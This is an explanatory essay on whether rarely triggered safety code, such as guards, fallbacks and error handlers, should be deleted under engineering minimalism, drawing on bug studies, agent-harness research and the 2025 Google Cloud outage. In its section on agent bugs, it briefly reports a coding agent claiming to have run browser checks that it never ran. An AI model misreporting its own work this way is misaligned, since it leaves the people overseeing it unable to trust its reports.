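# Engineering minimalism and the fate of rarely triggered safety code

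## What rarely triggered safety code is and why it gets deleted

Safety code is the part of a program meant to prevent or limit harm when something goes wrong. It includes checks that refuse dangerous requests, shutdown switches, and code that takes over when a disk or network fails. Some of it runs every day, but some goes unused for years until the event it was written for occurs. Until then, engineers spend time reading and testing it and see no effect. That makes it an obvious candidate for deletion under engineering minimalism, the practice of removing every part a system can work without. The arguments for minimalism are good, but one of them rests on an assumption that holds for most code and not for rarely triggered safety code.

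### A function that deletes a file

The function below, in the programming language Python, deletes a file from a workspace, the one folder that the program may change.

```python
def delete_file(path):
    if not inside_workspace(path):      # guard
        raise PermissionError(path)
    try:
        remove(path)                    # normal path
    except FileLocked:
        remove_at_restart(path)         # fallback
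    except TapeJammed:
        eject_tape()                    # dead code
    except OSError as error:
        log_failure(path, error)        # error handler
        raise
```

Normally, the function checks that the file is inside the workspace and then removes it. The check is a *guard*, code that stops an operation unless a safety condition holds. Without it, a mistyped or malicious path could delete the operating system's files or another customer's. If `remove` fails, Python jumps to the first `except` line that matches the failure. If another program has locked the file, `remove_at_restart` schedules it for removal the next time the computer starts. This is a *fallback*, a different way of getting a result that is used only when the normal way fails. Other disk or file system faults go to an *error handler*, code that runs after an operation reports a failure. This one logs the failure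 and passes it on, so that the rest of the program does not continue as if the file were gone. The fallback is technically an error handler too, but it still delivers the result. A *demand* is an occasion that calls for one of these safeguards, such as a path outside the workspace, a locked file or a failing disk.

Suppose the program once wrote to magnetic tape, and a colleague removed the tape support years ago. Nothing left in the program can raise the error that the tape clause handles, so `eject_tape` can never run. The clause is *dead code*, a term that also covers code whose result nothing uses. The refusal, the fallback and the error handler are *dormant code*. They can run, and the program needs them, but only rarely.

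Suppose the function ran 40,000 times last year and every deletion went through. A counter on each line would read 40,000 for the guard's condition and for `remove`, and zero for everything else, so the counts would not distinguish `eject_tape` from `log_failure`. Removing either one would have left all 40,000 results unchanged. The same is true of the guard, because its condition was checked on every run but always gave the same result.

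Test *coverage*, the share of a program's code that a set of tests executes, tends to show the same pattern. The code here has seven lines, not counting those that only mark structure (`def`, `try`, `except`). A test that deletes one ordinary file executes two of them, for a coverage of 29 per cent. A second test with a path outside the workspace also executes the refusal. The tape line runs only if a test fakes the tape error, and the error handler runs only if a test simulates a broken disk. To tell the two apart, an engineer has to know what could still raise each error, which counts of past runs don't show.

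AI agents have safety code of the same kind. An *AI agent* is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. Its *harness* is everything around the model that makes this possible: the prompts, tools, permissions and code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the term similarly. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" but warns that usage varies.

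A *safeguard* is any measure that blocks or limits a harm. In an agent, it may be code, configuration or plain instructions to the model. A typical safeguard is a confirmation step before deletion. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, includes a sample instruction to ask the user before deleting files or branches or dropping database tables. In an agent that mostly edits text, such an instruction might not be needed for months. Because it is prose, it also has no execution count to show that it hasn't been used, as a line of code can.

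### The case for deleting

The slogan "you aren't gonna need it", or YAGNI, expresses the minimalism of extreme programming, a method of developing software in small steps. Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, traces it to a project on which the programmer Chet Hendrickson kept listing capabilities that the system would soon need, and Kent Beck answered each one with that phrase. Fowler lists four drawbacks of building a feature before it is needed: the work itself, the delay to whatever the team could have built instead, the added difficulty of changing a system with more code in it, and the repair if the feature turns out to be badly designed. Even a correct guess delays other work and makes later changes harder. Most guesses are also wrong. Fowler cites an analysis of features at Microsoft in which only a third improved the metrics they were meant to improve.

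In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Beck argues that the slogan still applies now that language models write code at almost no cost. His reason is that building early gives up the option of building the right thing once the facts are known, and this loss doesn't depend on how much the code costs to write. He had a model write much of the article, for other models to read.

Read strictly, YAGNI barely applies to safety code. Fowler limits it to "presumptive features", meaning code for something that users cannot yet use, and Beck explains it as "If you need it, build it." The guard in `delete_file` protects an operation that people use today, and only the need for the guard lies in the future. But people can easily move from "we don't need this feature yet" to "we have never needed this check", since the slogan sounds equally convincing in both cases.

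Elon Musk's version goes further, because it calls for removing what already exists. *During 'the most concentrated pain' in his life, Elon Musk saved Tesla* (Confino, 2023) recounts, from Walter Isaacson's biography, how Musk worked out a five-step "algorithm" in 2017 and 2018, while Tesla was struggling to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. The steps are to question every requirement, delete any part of the process you can, simplify and optimise, speed up, and only then automate. The first step applied to safety regulations as well as to the number of bolts in a part.

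In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from 2024, Musk says of the deletion step that people who are not "forced to put back at least 10%" of what they delete are not deleting enough. He argues that engineers remember, with some pain, the one part they left out three years ago and turned out to need, so they overcorrect and fill the design with precautions. A team that never has to restore anything has therefore kept a lot that it could do without. Musk tells his staff in advance that some of the deletions will be mistakes. Fowler similarly says that YAGNI's failures are rare, hard to spot beforehand, and much easier to remember than the savings.

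Smaller systems also tend to be more reliable. According to *Simplicity*, a chapter on how Google runs its large services, every new line of code is "to some extent" a liability, and a smaller project is easier to understand, easier to test and often less buggy. Attackers also can't exploit code that has been removed. Ten components can interact in 45 pairs and eight in only 28, so removing a fifth of the components removes more than a third of the possible pairs. A chapter of the same title in Google's later workbook describes how components and connections pile up as teams add features, and how complexity grows unless somebody works against it.

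Two engineers apply the argument directly to safety code. In *Cold Paths*, Kellogg calls a rarely taken route through a program a cold path, and argues that every bug sits in a path colder than any its programmers tested. He concludes that the best way to handle a cold path is not to have it. He cites the company Azul, which reportedly hardened a garbage collector (the component that reclaims unused memory) in four years instead of the usual ten by avoiding nearly all such paths, though he says he never verified the figures. In *Sometimes the Fix Is the Problem*, Pittis (2020) asks why teams respond to incidents by adding validation and sanity checks, which add complexity, when they could remove components.

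This is the most persuasive argument for minimalism, since it makes deletion a safety measure. A handler that nobody has exercised may well be broken, and a broken handler can do harm. The argument supports removing the *need* for a rare path, by designing the system so that the failure cannot arise or the ordinary code already deals with it. It does not support removing a handler when the failure can still happen and no other code handles it.

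Anthropic's guide includes a sample instruction for models that tend to overengineer, and it depends on the same distinction: "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen." The advice is hard to fault for scenarios that truly cannot happen, because code written to handle them would never run. But a programmer who has only watched the system run can't tell whether a scenario is impossible or just hasn't happened yet.

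Another, simpler motive is to save money, since a cut shows savings within the quarter and someone gets credit for them. In *Some risks of coordinating only sometimes*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes that spare capacity for recovering from failures is very seldom used, which makes it "an attractive target to be optimized away", and that people are poor at planning for rare events.

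### What "delete, then restore" assumes

Google's chapter dismisses programmers' worry that they might need the code later. Source control, which stores every past version of a program, makes a deletion easy to reverse. Restoring the guard in `delete_file`, for example, would take a minute. But the method also assumes that somebody will soon notice a wrong deletion, before it does more harm than the simplification did good.

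Users quickly notice a broken feature. If a programmer deletes the `remove` line by mistake, the next person who tries to delete a file will complain that same day. The programmer can then trace the problem to that morning's change after only one user has been annoyed.

A safeguard that meets a demand on average once in ten years gives no such signal. If demands arrive at random, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is 0.8 per cent for the first month and 9.5 per cent for the first year. A demand becomes more likely than not only after almost seven years, and by then the person who deleted the safeguard has probably changed jobs.

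This makes the ten per cent target a poor test of whether a team has deleted too much. Suppose a team deletes 100 parts, of which 80 are useless, ten are features that people use daily, and ten are safeguards needed about once a decade. The team restores all ten features within days. Over the first year, about one of the safeguards is needed and restored. The team has now restored eleven parts and met the target, but nine safeguards are still missing. A second team deletes 90 useless parts and ten safeguards, but no features. It restores about one part in the year, so by Musk's reasoning it should have deleted more. The restoration rate counts only the mistakes that people notice, so a team that has deleted safeguards nobody has needed yet can appear too cautious.

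People usually discover that a safeguard was wrongly deleted when the harm occurs. The first sign that `delete_file` has lost its guard may be that a customer's records are gone, and source control can restore the guard but not the records. Musk has also defended the method outside engineering. The Daily Herald's *Musk claims DOGE ‘restored’ Ebola prevention effort. Officials disagree* reports him telling a cabinet meeting that his cost-cutting service had accidentally cancelled work to prevent the spread of Ebola, and had restored it immediately with no interruption. Current and former officials of the affected aid agency said that this was wrong. When a programme's purpose is prevention, even whether it has been restored can be disputed.

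The premise can hold for some safety code when the system is large enough. A fault that strikes one machine once in ten years strikes a fleet of a thousand machines about twice a week, so engineers will soon notice if its handler is missing. Brooker makes this point about single-machine failures in large systems, which happen so often that production continuously validates the code that handles them. Failures that hit many machines together, from a power cut or a shared software bug, remain rare however large the fleet grows, and the response to them is typically untested at the system's current size.

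Tests can also make the premise hold. A test that passes `delete_file` a path outside the workspace would fail within minutes if the guard were removed. Fowler makes self-testing code a condition of YAGNI, which without it "turns from a beneficial practice into a curse". But whoever deletes a guard as useless is likely to delete its test in the same change.

### Chesterton's fence

The usual counterargument is a passage from G. K. Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*, reproduced in *Taking a Fence Down* by The Society of G.K. Chesterton. A reformer comes upon a fence across a road and says, "I don’t see the use of this; let us clear it away." A wiser reformer refuses for exactly that reason and tells him to go away and think. When he can come back and say what the fence is for, he may be allowed to destroy it.

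Under Chesterton's rule, code stays until somebody explains why it is there, whereas Musk's rule removes it unless somebody shows a need for it. Chesterton's rule suits dormant code because execution records don't show why the code was written. Under it, engineers also can't conclude that code is useless just because line counters show that it hasn't run.

However, it sets no limit on how long to look for the reason behind a check. Taken literally, it requires keeping a check forever if its author left without explaining it in a comment. The same applies to `eject_tape` and every other relic whose history nobody can recover, so old code accumulates.

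What a check does now may also differ from what it was built to do. Google's workbook chapter cites Hyrum's law, which holds that over time the users of a software interface come to depend on every aspect of how it works, including aspects its developers never promised. An engineer can therefore establish that a check's original purpose has lapsed and still break something by removing it. A check with an excellent purpose may also have stopped working, so an engineer who knows what it is for may still not know whether it would work when triggered.

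Chesterton says only that he "may" let a reformer remove something once the reformer can explain its purpose. The purpose of the guard in `delete_file` is obvious to anyone who reads it, but so is the purpose of many checks that are not worth keeping. Someone still has to weigh the harm the guard prevents, and how often it is needed, against the burden of keeping it, and Chesterton does not explain how to do that.

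## What studies of error-handling bugs have found

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) found striking evidence that rarely exercised handlers are often broken. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, they examined failures in five programs that spread data or computation over many machines, and traced 92 per cent of the worst ones to bad error handling. That figure could be a reason to delete handlers or to repair them, depending on how the researchers arrived at it.

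### Forty-eight catastrophic failures

The programs were the databases Cassandra, HBase and Redis, the file system HDFS, and Hadoop MapReduce, which runs large computations. All five are supposed to keep working when individual machines fail. Their bug trackers listed 17,216 failures, and the researchers drew a random sample of 198, about 40 per program. They used only reports from 2010 or later with a priority of "major" or higher, and excluded those written by the person responsible for the fix, since these probably came from internal testing. Two people analysed each failure separately before agreeing on a verdict, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures.

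A failure counted as catastrophic if it kept all or most users from using the system normally. In practice, this meant that the whole cluster of machines went down or hung, or that all or most user data disappeared. A bug that left every file with too few backup copies did not count, because users could still read and write. Forty-eight failures met the definition, 21 of them in HBase and two in Cassandra.

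In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures, the software detected the original problem, such as a hardware fault, a bug or a wrong setting, and signalled an error that it could have survived, but the code for handling that error was wrong. In all but one case, the programmers had remembered to check for the error. Only a quarter of the 150 less severe failures involved bad error handling.

| Fault | Share of the 48 | What would have revealed it |
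|---|---|---|
| Handler ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% | Reading the handler |
| Handler caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8% | Reading the handler |
| Handler was unfinished, with a "TODO" comment | 2% | Reading the handler |
| Handler failed every time it ran | 23% | Any test that ran it |
| Handler missed a complicated situation | 34% | Deep knowledge of the system |
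| Error handling was not at fault | 8% | – |

Ignored errors, needless shutdowns and unfinished handlers, which the researchers call trivial mistakes, make up 35 per cent. Together with the handlers that failed every time, they make up the 58 per cent that simple tests or a careful reading would have caught. The code below shows one real case of each kind of trivial mistake, simplified and rewritten in Python.

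```python
# HBase: the handler ignores the error
try:
    split(region)
except Exception:
    log("split failed")

# HDFS: the handler catches too much and shuts down
try:
    coordinator.register(this_machine)
except BaseException:          # meant only for a wrong version
    sys.exit(-1)

# MapReduce: nobody finished the handler
try:
    contact_resource_manager()
except IOError:
    # TODO
    log("error event: shutting down")
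```

HBase stores a table in pieces called regions, and splits a region in two when it grows too large. In the failure shown here, HBase had already removed the old region from its index when the file system returned an error. The handler logged the error and the program continued, without restoring the old region or creating the new ones. The error handler in `delete_file` also logs the error, but then passes it on with `raise`. If someone removed `raise` to simplify the code, the handler would have the same fault as HBase's.

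The HDFS programmers wanted a storage machine to shut down only if it was running the wrong version of the software. But their handler caught every kind of error, so when the coordinating machine had a brief glitch, every storage machine shut down. In the MapReduce case, jobs hung after a rare restart of the component that assigns machines to them. The user who reported the bug had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill the leftover processes.

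A handler that fails every time it runs can still go unnoticed if the error is rare enough. In another HBase failure, a server died at an awkward moment while the cluster was moving a region. The coordinator received an error because the region was already open, and the handler for that error shut down the entire cluster. Any test that triggered the error would have exposed the bug, but nobody had written one.

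It is harder to blame the programmers for the complicated cases. In one, an HDFS client had faulty memory, so almost every block of data it read looked corrupt. The client reported one copy after another as damaged, and the coordinator accepted the reports and marked the blocks as unrecoverable for everyone. The reporting system was a safeguard, and it would have worked correctly for an ordinary damaged disk.

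Yuan and colleagues also found many empty handlers with comments saying the error could not occur. One in HBase, marked "Will never happen", handled errors from creating a time range from `timestamp` to `timestamp + 1`. The code raises an error if the end comes before the start, which looks impossible here. But computers store such numbers in a fixed amount of space, so adding one to the largest possible value produces a negative number. The developers later fixed the handler. Anthropic's advice on impossible scenarios relies on this kind of judgement, and here a programmer got it wrong even though the relevant code was only a few lines long.

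Most of these failures are easy to reproduce once the events that trigger them are known. Of all 198 failures, 98 per cent need no more than three machines, and 77 per cent can be reproduced by a unit test, which checks one small piece of a program. Finding the triggering events is harder, because most failures take two or more, usually in a particular order, and 38 per cent occur only in long-running systems. The researchers therefore recommend starting at each error handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it.

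### Aspirator

The trivial mistakes are regular enough for a program to find. The researchers wrote Aspirator, a program that analyzes compiled Java code without running it. For each instruction that can raise an error, Aspirator identifies the handler that would catch it. It issues a warning if the handler is empty or only writes to a log, if the handler's source code contains "TODO" or "FIXME", or if the handler catches a broad class of errors and shuts the program down.

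Some empty handlers are harmless because the lines after them check whether the operation worked. Aspirator skips these handlers when it can detect the check. For their own runs, the researchers also configured it to ignore errors from missing files and any errors during shutdown or clean-up, because these seldom matter.

The researchers ran the tool on nine systems with a total of 36,745 handlers, and it took less than 15 seconds for each system. It found 121 bugs, meaning handlers that could clearly lead to a failure if the error occurred. Another 379 warnings concerned bad practices whose consequences the researchers couldn't determine, and 115 were false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. Of the 143, 85 were bugs and 58 were bad practices that the developers agreed were worth correcting. The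 developers had fixed 73 by the time of publication.

Not every developer welcomed Aspirator's findings. One wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". The researchers then ran Aspirator on its own code and found five empty handlers, which they had added to make the program compile.

### Handlers that worked left no report

The sample contains only failures, so the 92 per cent is not the chance that an error handler does harm. When a handler dealt with an error properly, users noticed nothing and filed no report, so the event could not enter the sample. The study itself notes that it did not expose the many errors that the programs caught and handled correctly.

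Suppose a system's error handlers meet 10,000 errors, each of which would crash the system if nothing handled it. They handle 9,954 correctly and fail on 46, which causes 46 crashes. Another four crashes have nothing to do with error handling. An investigator who studies the 50 crashes will find bad error handling in 46 of them, or 92 per cent. Yet the handlers worked 99.5 per cent of the time, and without them there would have been 10,004 crashes. If they had met only 60 errors and failed on the same 46, the investigator would still find 92 per cent, although the handlers would have worked less than a quarter of the time. An investigator who sees only the crashes can't distinguish these two systems, and deleting the handlers would have caused more crashes in both.

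The example assumes that every unhandled error causes a crash, which overstates the benefit of handlers. Some errors are harmless unless a handler responds too drastically, as in the HDFS shutdown. Deleting such a handler could help, depending on where the error goes next. In Java or Python, an error that no handler catches passes up to the calling code, and if nothing there catches it either, it stops that part of the program. An empty handler lets the program continue after an error, so removing it turns a silent failure into a visible one. That might have been an improvement in the HBase case, but it wouldn't have restored the missing region. The developers fixed all three cases in the code above by adding handling, which retried the operation in two cases and cleaned up after it in the third.

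The design of these five programs is also a reason to expect a high figure, however good their handlers are. They are built to survive the failure of single machines, so for one fault to take down the whole cluster, something that should have contained it usually has to fail too. Catastrophes will therefore tend to involve bad error handling. The share can be much lower in other kinds of software. Yuan and colleagues cite a study of an IBM operating system in the late 1980s, in which faulty error recovery caused 36 per cent of the high-impact failures.

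The published percentages imply that about half of the failures with bad error handling were catastrophic, compared with about three per cent of the rest. At least among reported failures, bad handling is therefore a strong sign that a failure will be catastrophic. Aspirator's results also show how often handlers are faulty, which the 92 per cent figure does not. The tool found about one definite bug for every 300 handlers, or one bug or bad practice for every 73. The true rates must be higher, because it recognises only three kinds of mistake, but these results don't support the idea that most handlers are worse than no handler at all.

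The study is a poor reason to delete a handler, although it is a good reason to doubt that the handler works. An empty or unfinished handler is probably a gap in the system's protection. The right response depends on whether the error can still occur, and the failure reports don't show that for any particular handler.

### Errors that get lost on the way

Another way to avoid the selection problem is to count code instead of failures. *EIO* (Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues, 2008) did this for all the file systems in version 2.6 of the Linux operating system and for three major families of storage drivers, the programs that control disks. This software is written in C, where a function typically reports a failure by returning a number called an error code. If the caller doesn't save and check that number, the program continues as though the operation had succeeded.

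The researchers wrote a tool that traced 34 common error codes from the function that produced them to the point where they were no longer passed on. Of the 9,022 calls that returned one of these codes, 1,153, or 13 per cent, had the code discarded by the caller. That rate is for the whole code base, not a sample. The count is lenient, because an error counted as handled if the caller checked for it, whatever the caller did next. However, the tool can't determine how many of the lost codes would have mattered.

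Callers dropped 19.6 per cent of the error codes from write operations and 4.3 per cent of those from reads. The dropped read errors all came from fetching data ahead of time, which the system can do again. A lost write error is more serious because a user may believe that data is safely on disk when it isn't. To confirm the danger, the researchers made a disk fail while the system was repairing its files after a crash. The repair code discarded the error, so the repair could fail without anyone finding out.

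Many of these omissions were probably deliberate. About three quarters of the lost error codes came from functions whose callers ignored the result more often than not. For one function, 53 of 54 callers ignored it, which the researchers accept may be safe. But they also know of cases where programmers ignored an error because they had no way to recover from it, as with certain write failures in the ext3 file system. One function in Apple's HFS file system returns an error next to the comment "panic?", apparently because the programmer hoped its callers would halt the system. Three of its four callers discard the error.

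Lost error codes can also mislead anyone looking for code to delete. If a call drops the only error code that triggers a recovery routine, the routine will never run and will look exactly like dead code. The bug is in the call, so deleting the routine makes the program consistent but doesn't make the files any safer.

### Retrying, and how it goes wrong

Trying again is the most obvious response to a temporary failure, and Yuan and colleagues' examples might suggest that it is an easy repair. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again*, studied 70 retry bugs in eight open-source programs, Hadoop's components and HBase among them, from reports between 2018 and 2023. The bugs fall almost evenly into three groups:

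- In 36 per cent, the program made the wrong decision about whether to retry. It gave up on a temporary error, repeated an operation that could never succeed, or had no working retry where one was possible.
- In 33 per cent, the timing was wrong. Some programs retried without a pause and flooded a struggling server. Others had a missing or faulty limit on the number of attempts.
- In 31 per cent, the retry itself went wrong, often because the failed attempt had left files or records behind that got in the way of the next one.

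A correct handler can also become wrong without anyone editing it. HBase depends on a separate library, ZooKeeper, to coordinate its machines. After an upgrade, ZooKeeper began returning a new temporary error, and for over a year nobody noticed that HBase wasn't retrying requests that failed with it.

The programs each have thousands of unit tests, and close to ten per cent of those tests run code that could retry. They almost never trigger a retry, because temporary errors rarely occur on a test machine. At most one test in 200 deliberately raises such an error, and most of those check only that the right handler catches it. Test coverage can therefore be high even if no test has triggered a retry.

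Stoica and colleagues built a toolkit, Wasabi, that reuses a program's existing tests but raises errors at the points where the program might retry an operation. It raises an error once to see whether the program recovers cleanly, and 100 times to see whether it ever stops retrying or pauses between attempts. A language model, GPT-4, helps locate the retries, since programmers write them in so many ways that conventional analysis misses some. Wasabi also checks the source code without running it. In all, it reported 191 problems, of which 109 were real bugs.

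Like Yuan and colleagues' sample, the 70 bugs came from a collection of failures, so the percentages describe how retries go wrong, not how often they do. Still, the bugs weaken the idea that keeping a handler is automatically the cautious choice, because a retry with no pause and no limit can turn a brief overload into a long outage.

### Error handling in AI agents

An agent's harness can handle a failed tool call in code, for example by retrying it, or it can pass the error message to the model and use its output to determine the next step. The harness also has to handle failures that ordinary programs don't have, such as model output that is in the wrong format or describes work the model never did.

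Research on this is recent, and much of it again starts from bug reports. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, analysed 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. A quarter were in the layer that sends requests to models and interprets their replies, more than in any other layer. Only 47 per cent of the fixes to that layer came with a test, so if someone accidentally removed one of the other fixes, the mistake might well go unnoticed.

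Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for cases where a model did something unexpected and the harness mishandled it. They started with 32,373 issues from the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI, read 3,037 by hand, and found 255 such cases. In 108 of these, the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result. Another 71 ended in a crash, 34 gave an error message instead of an answer, 33 got stuck in endless retry loops, and nine hung.

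In one silent case, Codex had edited several files when the harness shortened the conversation to save space. The summary left out the edits, so the agent made a new plan as if it had just started. In another, the agent reported running a series of checks in a browser, but the harness had no record of them. A simple comparison with the harness's records would have caught the false report. The count of 108 may well be too low, because people can report only the silent errors they notice. Users often asked for guards in the harness, while developers sometimes blamed the model instead.

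Experiments avoid this problem because they also record the runs in which nothing goes wrong. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a 1,350-cell experiment with faults in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The average task score fell from 8.08 out of ten to 3.23. The larger of two OpenAI models had six times as many parameters as the smaller one but kept no greater share of its score. The choice of agent software made a difference. The paper interprets this as evidence that error handling in the agent software matters more than model size. That is plausible, but agent software differs in many other ways, and results from two models in one family are weak evidence about stronger ones.

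Whether a retry in the harness helps also depends on the type of fault. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) added faults to recorded tool calls and replayed them to agents. For the weakest agent they tested, a retry raised the success rate after timeouts from as low as 30 per cent to 100 per cent. When a tool returned outdated information, the agent succeeded only three or four times in ten, with or without the added protection, because there was no error signal to trigger a handler.

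*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found that automatic retries in a coding agent's harness were redundant for one kind of fault. The experimenters gave the agent 102 tasks in which its connection to the machine running its code failed temporarily. The retry ran in all 102, but the agent had also recovered every time without it, because the model handled the failure itself. This is about as strong as evidence for deleting safety code gets, since the fault occurred in every run. Even so, 102 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about three per cent, and the result applies only to that model and that fault.

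Leaving retries to the model also carries a risk. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a careless retry could charge the customer twice. Services prevent this with an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the right key after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled an extra, unneeded key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, got all 40 right. A developer who drops the harness's retry code because the model can handle timeouts may therefore be relying on the wording of a tool description.

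### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025, a missing error handler helped to bring down dozens of Google's services in every region. Google's incident report, which a customer reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes a failure in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google Cloud has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May, engineers had added a feature for further quota checks. They released it one region at a time, the usual way to catch a bad change early. But the code that would fail ran only when someone introduced a certain kind of policy. Nobody did so during the release, so the code reached every region without having run in any of them.

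Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, somebody added a policy that contained blank fields. Quotas apply worldwide, so the system copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a value that wasn't there, and no handler caught the resulting error, so Service Control crashed. It restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. The careful regional release gave no protection, because the faulty code was already in every region when the policy reached them all at once.

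Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built the change with a "red button", a switch that turned off the new code, and within 40 minutes they had used it across the company's regions. Smaller regions soon recovered. In the larger ones, once the original problem was under control, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. The program lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes each copy wait longer after every failed attempt and varies the wait so that they don't all retry together. Stoica and colleagues found the same timing fault in a third of their retry bugs. In one large region, full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

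In its report, Google blames the lack of error handling and of a feature flag, a setting that would have let engineers switch the feature on gradually. Google says engineers would have caught the bug in staging if they had used a flag. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks how Google can know this, given that the bug stayed hidden for two weeks in live use. A flag would have helped only if somebody had also tried a policy that triggered the bug while the feature was on in a few places. He also points out that such explanations make the engineers look careless without showing why their decisions seemed reasonable at the time. He suspects that the missing backoff was hard to test for, because a system behaves differently during recovery than on a normal day.

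Both sides of the argument about minimalism can cite this outage. The crash happened in a new check and would not have occurred without it. Yet an error handler might have contained the crash, backoff would have shortened the recovery, and the red button, which had presumably never been needed before, ended the worst of the outage. Failure reports rarely record a success by dormant code like the button, and this one did so only because so much else had gone wrong.

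Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that if a check breaks, requests go through without it. This is sensible for a quota, where a missed check results in some extra usage, but less obviously right for other safeguards. In February 2026, according to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change disrupted the safety filter for the company's Gemini models, and customers received errors for almost two hours. If that filter had failed open, customers would have received unfiltered answers.

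## Telling dormant code from dead code

Before deleting a handler, an engineer needs to know whether the event it handles can still happen. Evidence can come from the program's structure, its tests, records of its use, and the history of the code. Checking them in that order makes sense because the structure alone sometimes settles the question, while researching the history takes up other people's time.

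### Static reachability

Static analysis examines a program without running it. One form, reachability analysis, begins at the points where execution can start, such as a main program or the web addresses a server answers, and follows every call and branch from there. Code it doesn't reach is dead, provided the analysis has followed every route execution could take. For the tape clause in `delete_file`, it would check whether anything inside `remove` could raise `TapeJammed`. If nothing can, the clause is dead. Only this step can prove code dead, because it covers every possible run, while the other three rely on what has happened so far.

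Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) gives a similar example, a branch that runs only for objects of the class `PhotoRenderer`. If no code creates such objects any more, the branch can be deleted.

It is hard to find every route by which a program can reach a piece of code. Many languages let a program build a function's name as text and call the function by that name, so no explicit call to it appears in the source. Web servers often keep a table that maps addresses to functions, and nothing in the source shows whether anybody still requests a given address. An analysis that misses a route like this will report live code as dead. If it instead assumes that any function might be called by name, it will find almost nothing to delete.

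Even without such features, no tool can find all dead code, as Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022) explain in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*. If a tool could always tell whether a given line can run, it could also tell whether any program ever finishes, by checking a line added at the very end. But then someone could write a program that runs the tool on its own code, loops forever if the tool predicts that it will finish, and finishes if the tool predicts a loop. Either prediction would be wrong, so the tool can't exist. Real tools must sometimes return "don't know", and an engineer who cares about safety has to treat that code as live.

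In practice, dead code mostly survives for mundane reasons. A forgotten debugging script may still refer to it, or a branch may depend on something outside the program, such as a settings file. If the code tests a setting, static analysis treats both outcomes as reachable, even if nobody has changed the setting in years.

Code that is provably dead may be dead only because of a bug. In 2014, Apple's code for secure connections contained a stray `goto fail` line, which jumped past the step that verified a server's signature. SEI CERT's secure-coding guidelines use this as an example of dead code. A tool that deleted the unreachable check would have removed the best clue to the security hole. The fix was to delete the stray line. Recovery routines that never run because a caller drops the error code, as in the Linux study, are also dead because of a bug.

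### Test coverage

A useful place to start is a coverage report, which lists the lines that no test has run. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of its software handbook, gives four possible explanations for such a line: nobody wrote down the requirement it meets, nobody wrote a test for it, it is dead, or it is meant for a different configuration. In the first two cases, the line belongs in the code and the project is missing a written requirement or a test.

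*Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) counts defensive paths among the justified gaps in coverage, but requires a documented reason for each gap, linked to the code. A 2010 working paper from the standards bodies ISO/IEC likewise accepts defensive code that runs only after a hardware failure. However, sources use the terms inconsistently. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats "dead" and "dormant" as synonyms and recommends removing such code where possible. Its summary definition includes "Code that is not executed", which, taken literally, would cover every error handler on a machine with no faults. NASA presumably does not mean this, but an engineer could easily quote the definition that way.

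Coverage can also make dead code look live, since a test can call a function that nothing else calls. A test run proves that code is live only if the test enters the program the way a user would and causes a real failure. Filling a small disk shows that a disk-full handler can run, but faking `TapeJammed`, an error that can't occur, shows only what the tape clause would do if it did.

### Production usage records

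Feathers's *Strategic Code Deletion* describes a simple way to collect usage records. The engineer adds a one-line probe with a label, the program records the label each time the line runs, and the engineer checks from time to time for labels that haven't appeared. A single appearance proves that the code is alive, but a missing label is weaker evidence that the code is dead than people tend to assume. Debloaters, which remove code that a chosen use of a program doesn't seem to need, often rely on this kind of evidence.

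If demands arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−λt). For a path needed once a year on average, the chance of seeing no run in 90 days is e^(−0.25), or about 78 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one run, the engineer has to wait about three years, when e^(−t) falls to 0.05.

| Average demand | No run in 90 days | No run in a year | Wait for a 95% chance of a run |
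|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 5% | Under 0.001% | 3 months |
| Once a year | 78% | 37% | 3 years |
| Once in ten years | 98% | 90% | 30 years |

Usually nobody knows the rate, so the engineer has to estimate an upper bound from a record in which the code was never triggered. Suppose each of *n* trials has the same probability *p* of triggering the code, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 0.05, since any larger *p* would make a record with no triggers even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It also gives the three per cent figure for the coding agent that recovered from all 102 connection failures.

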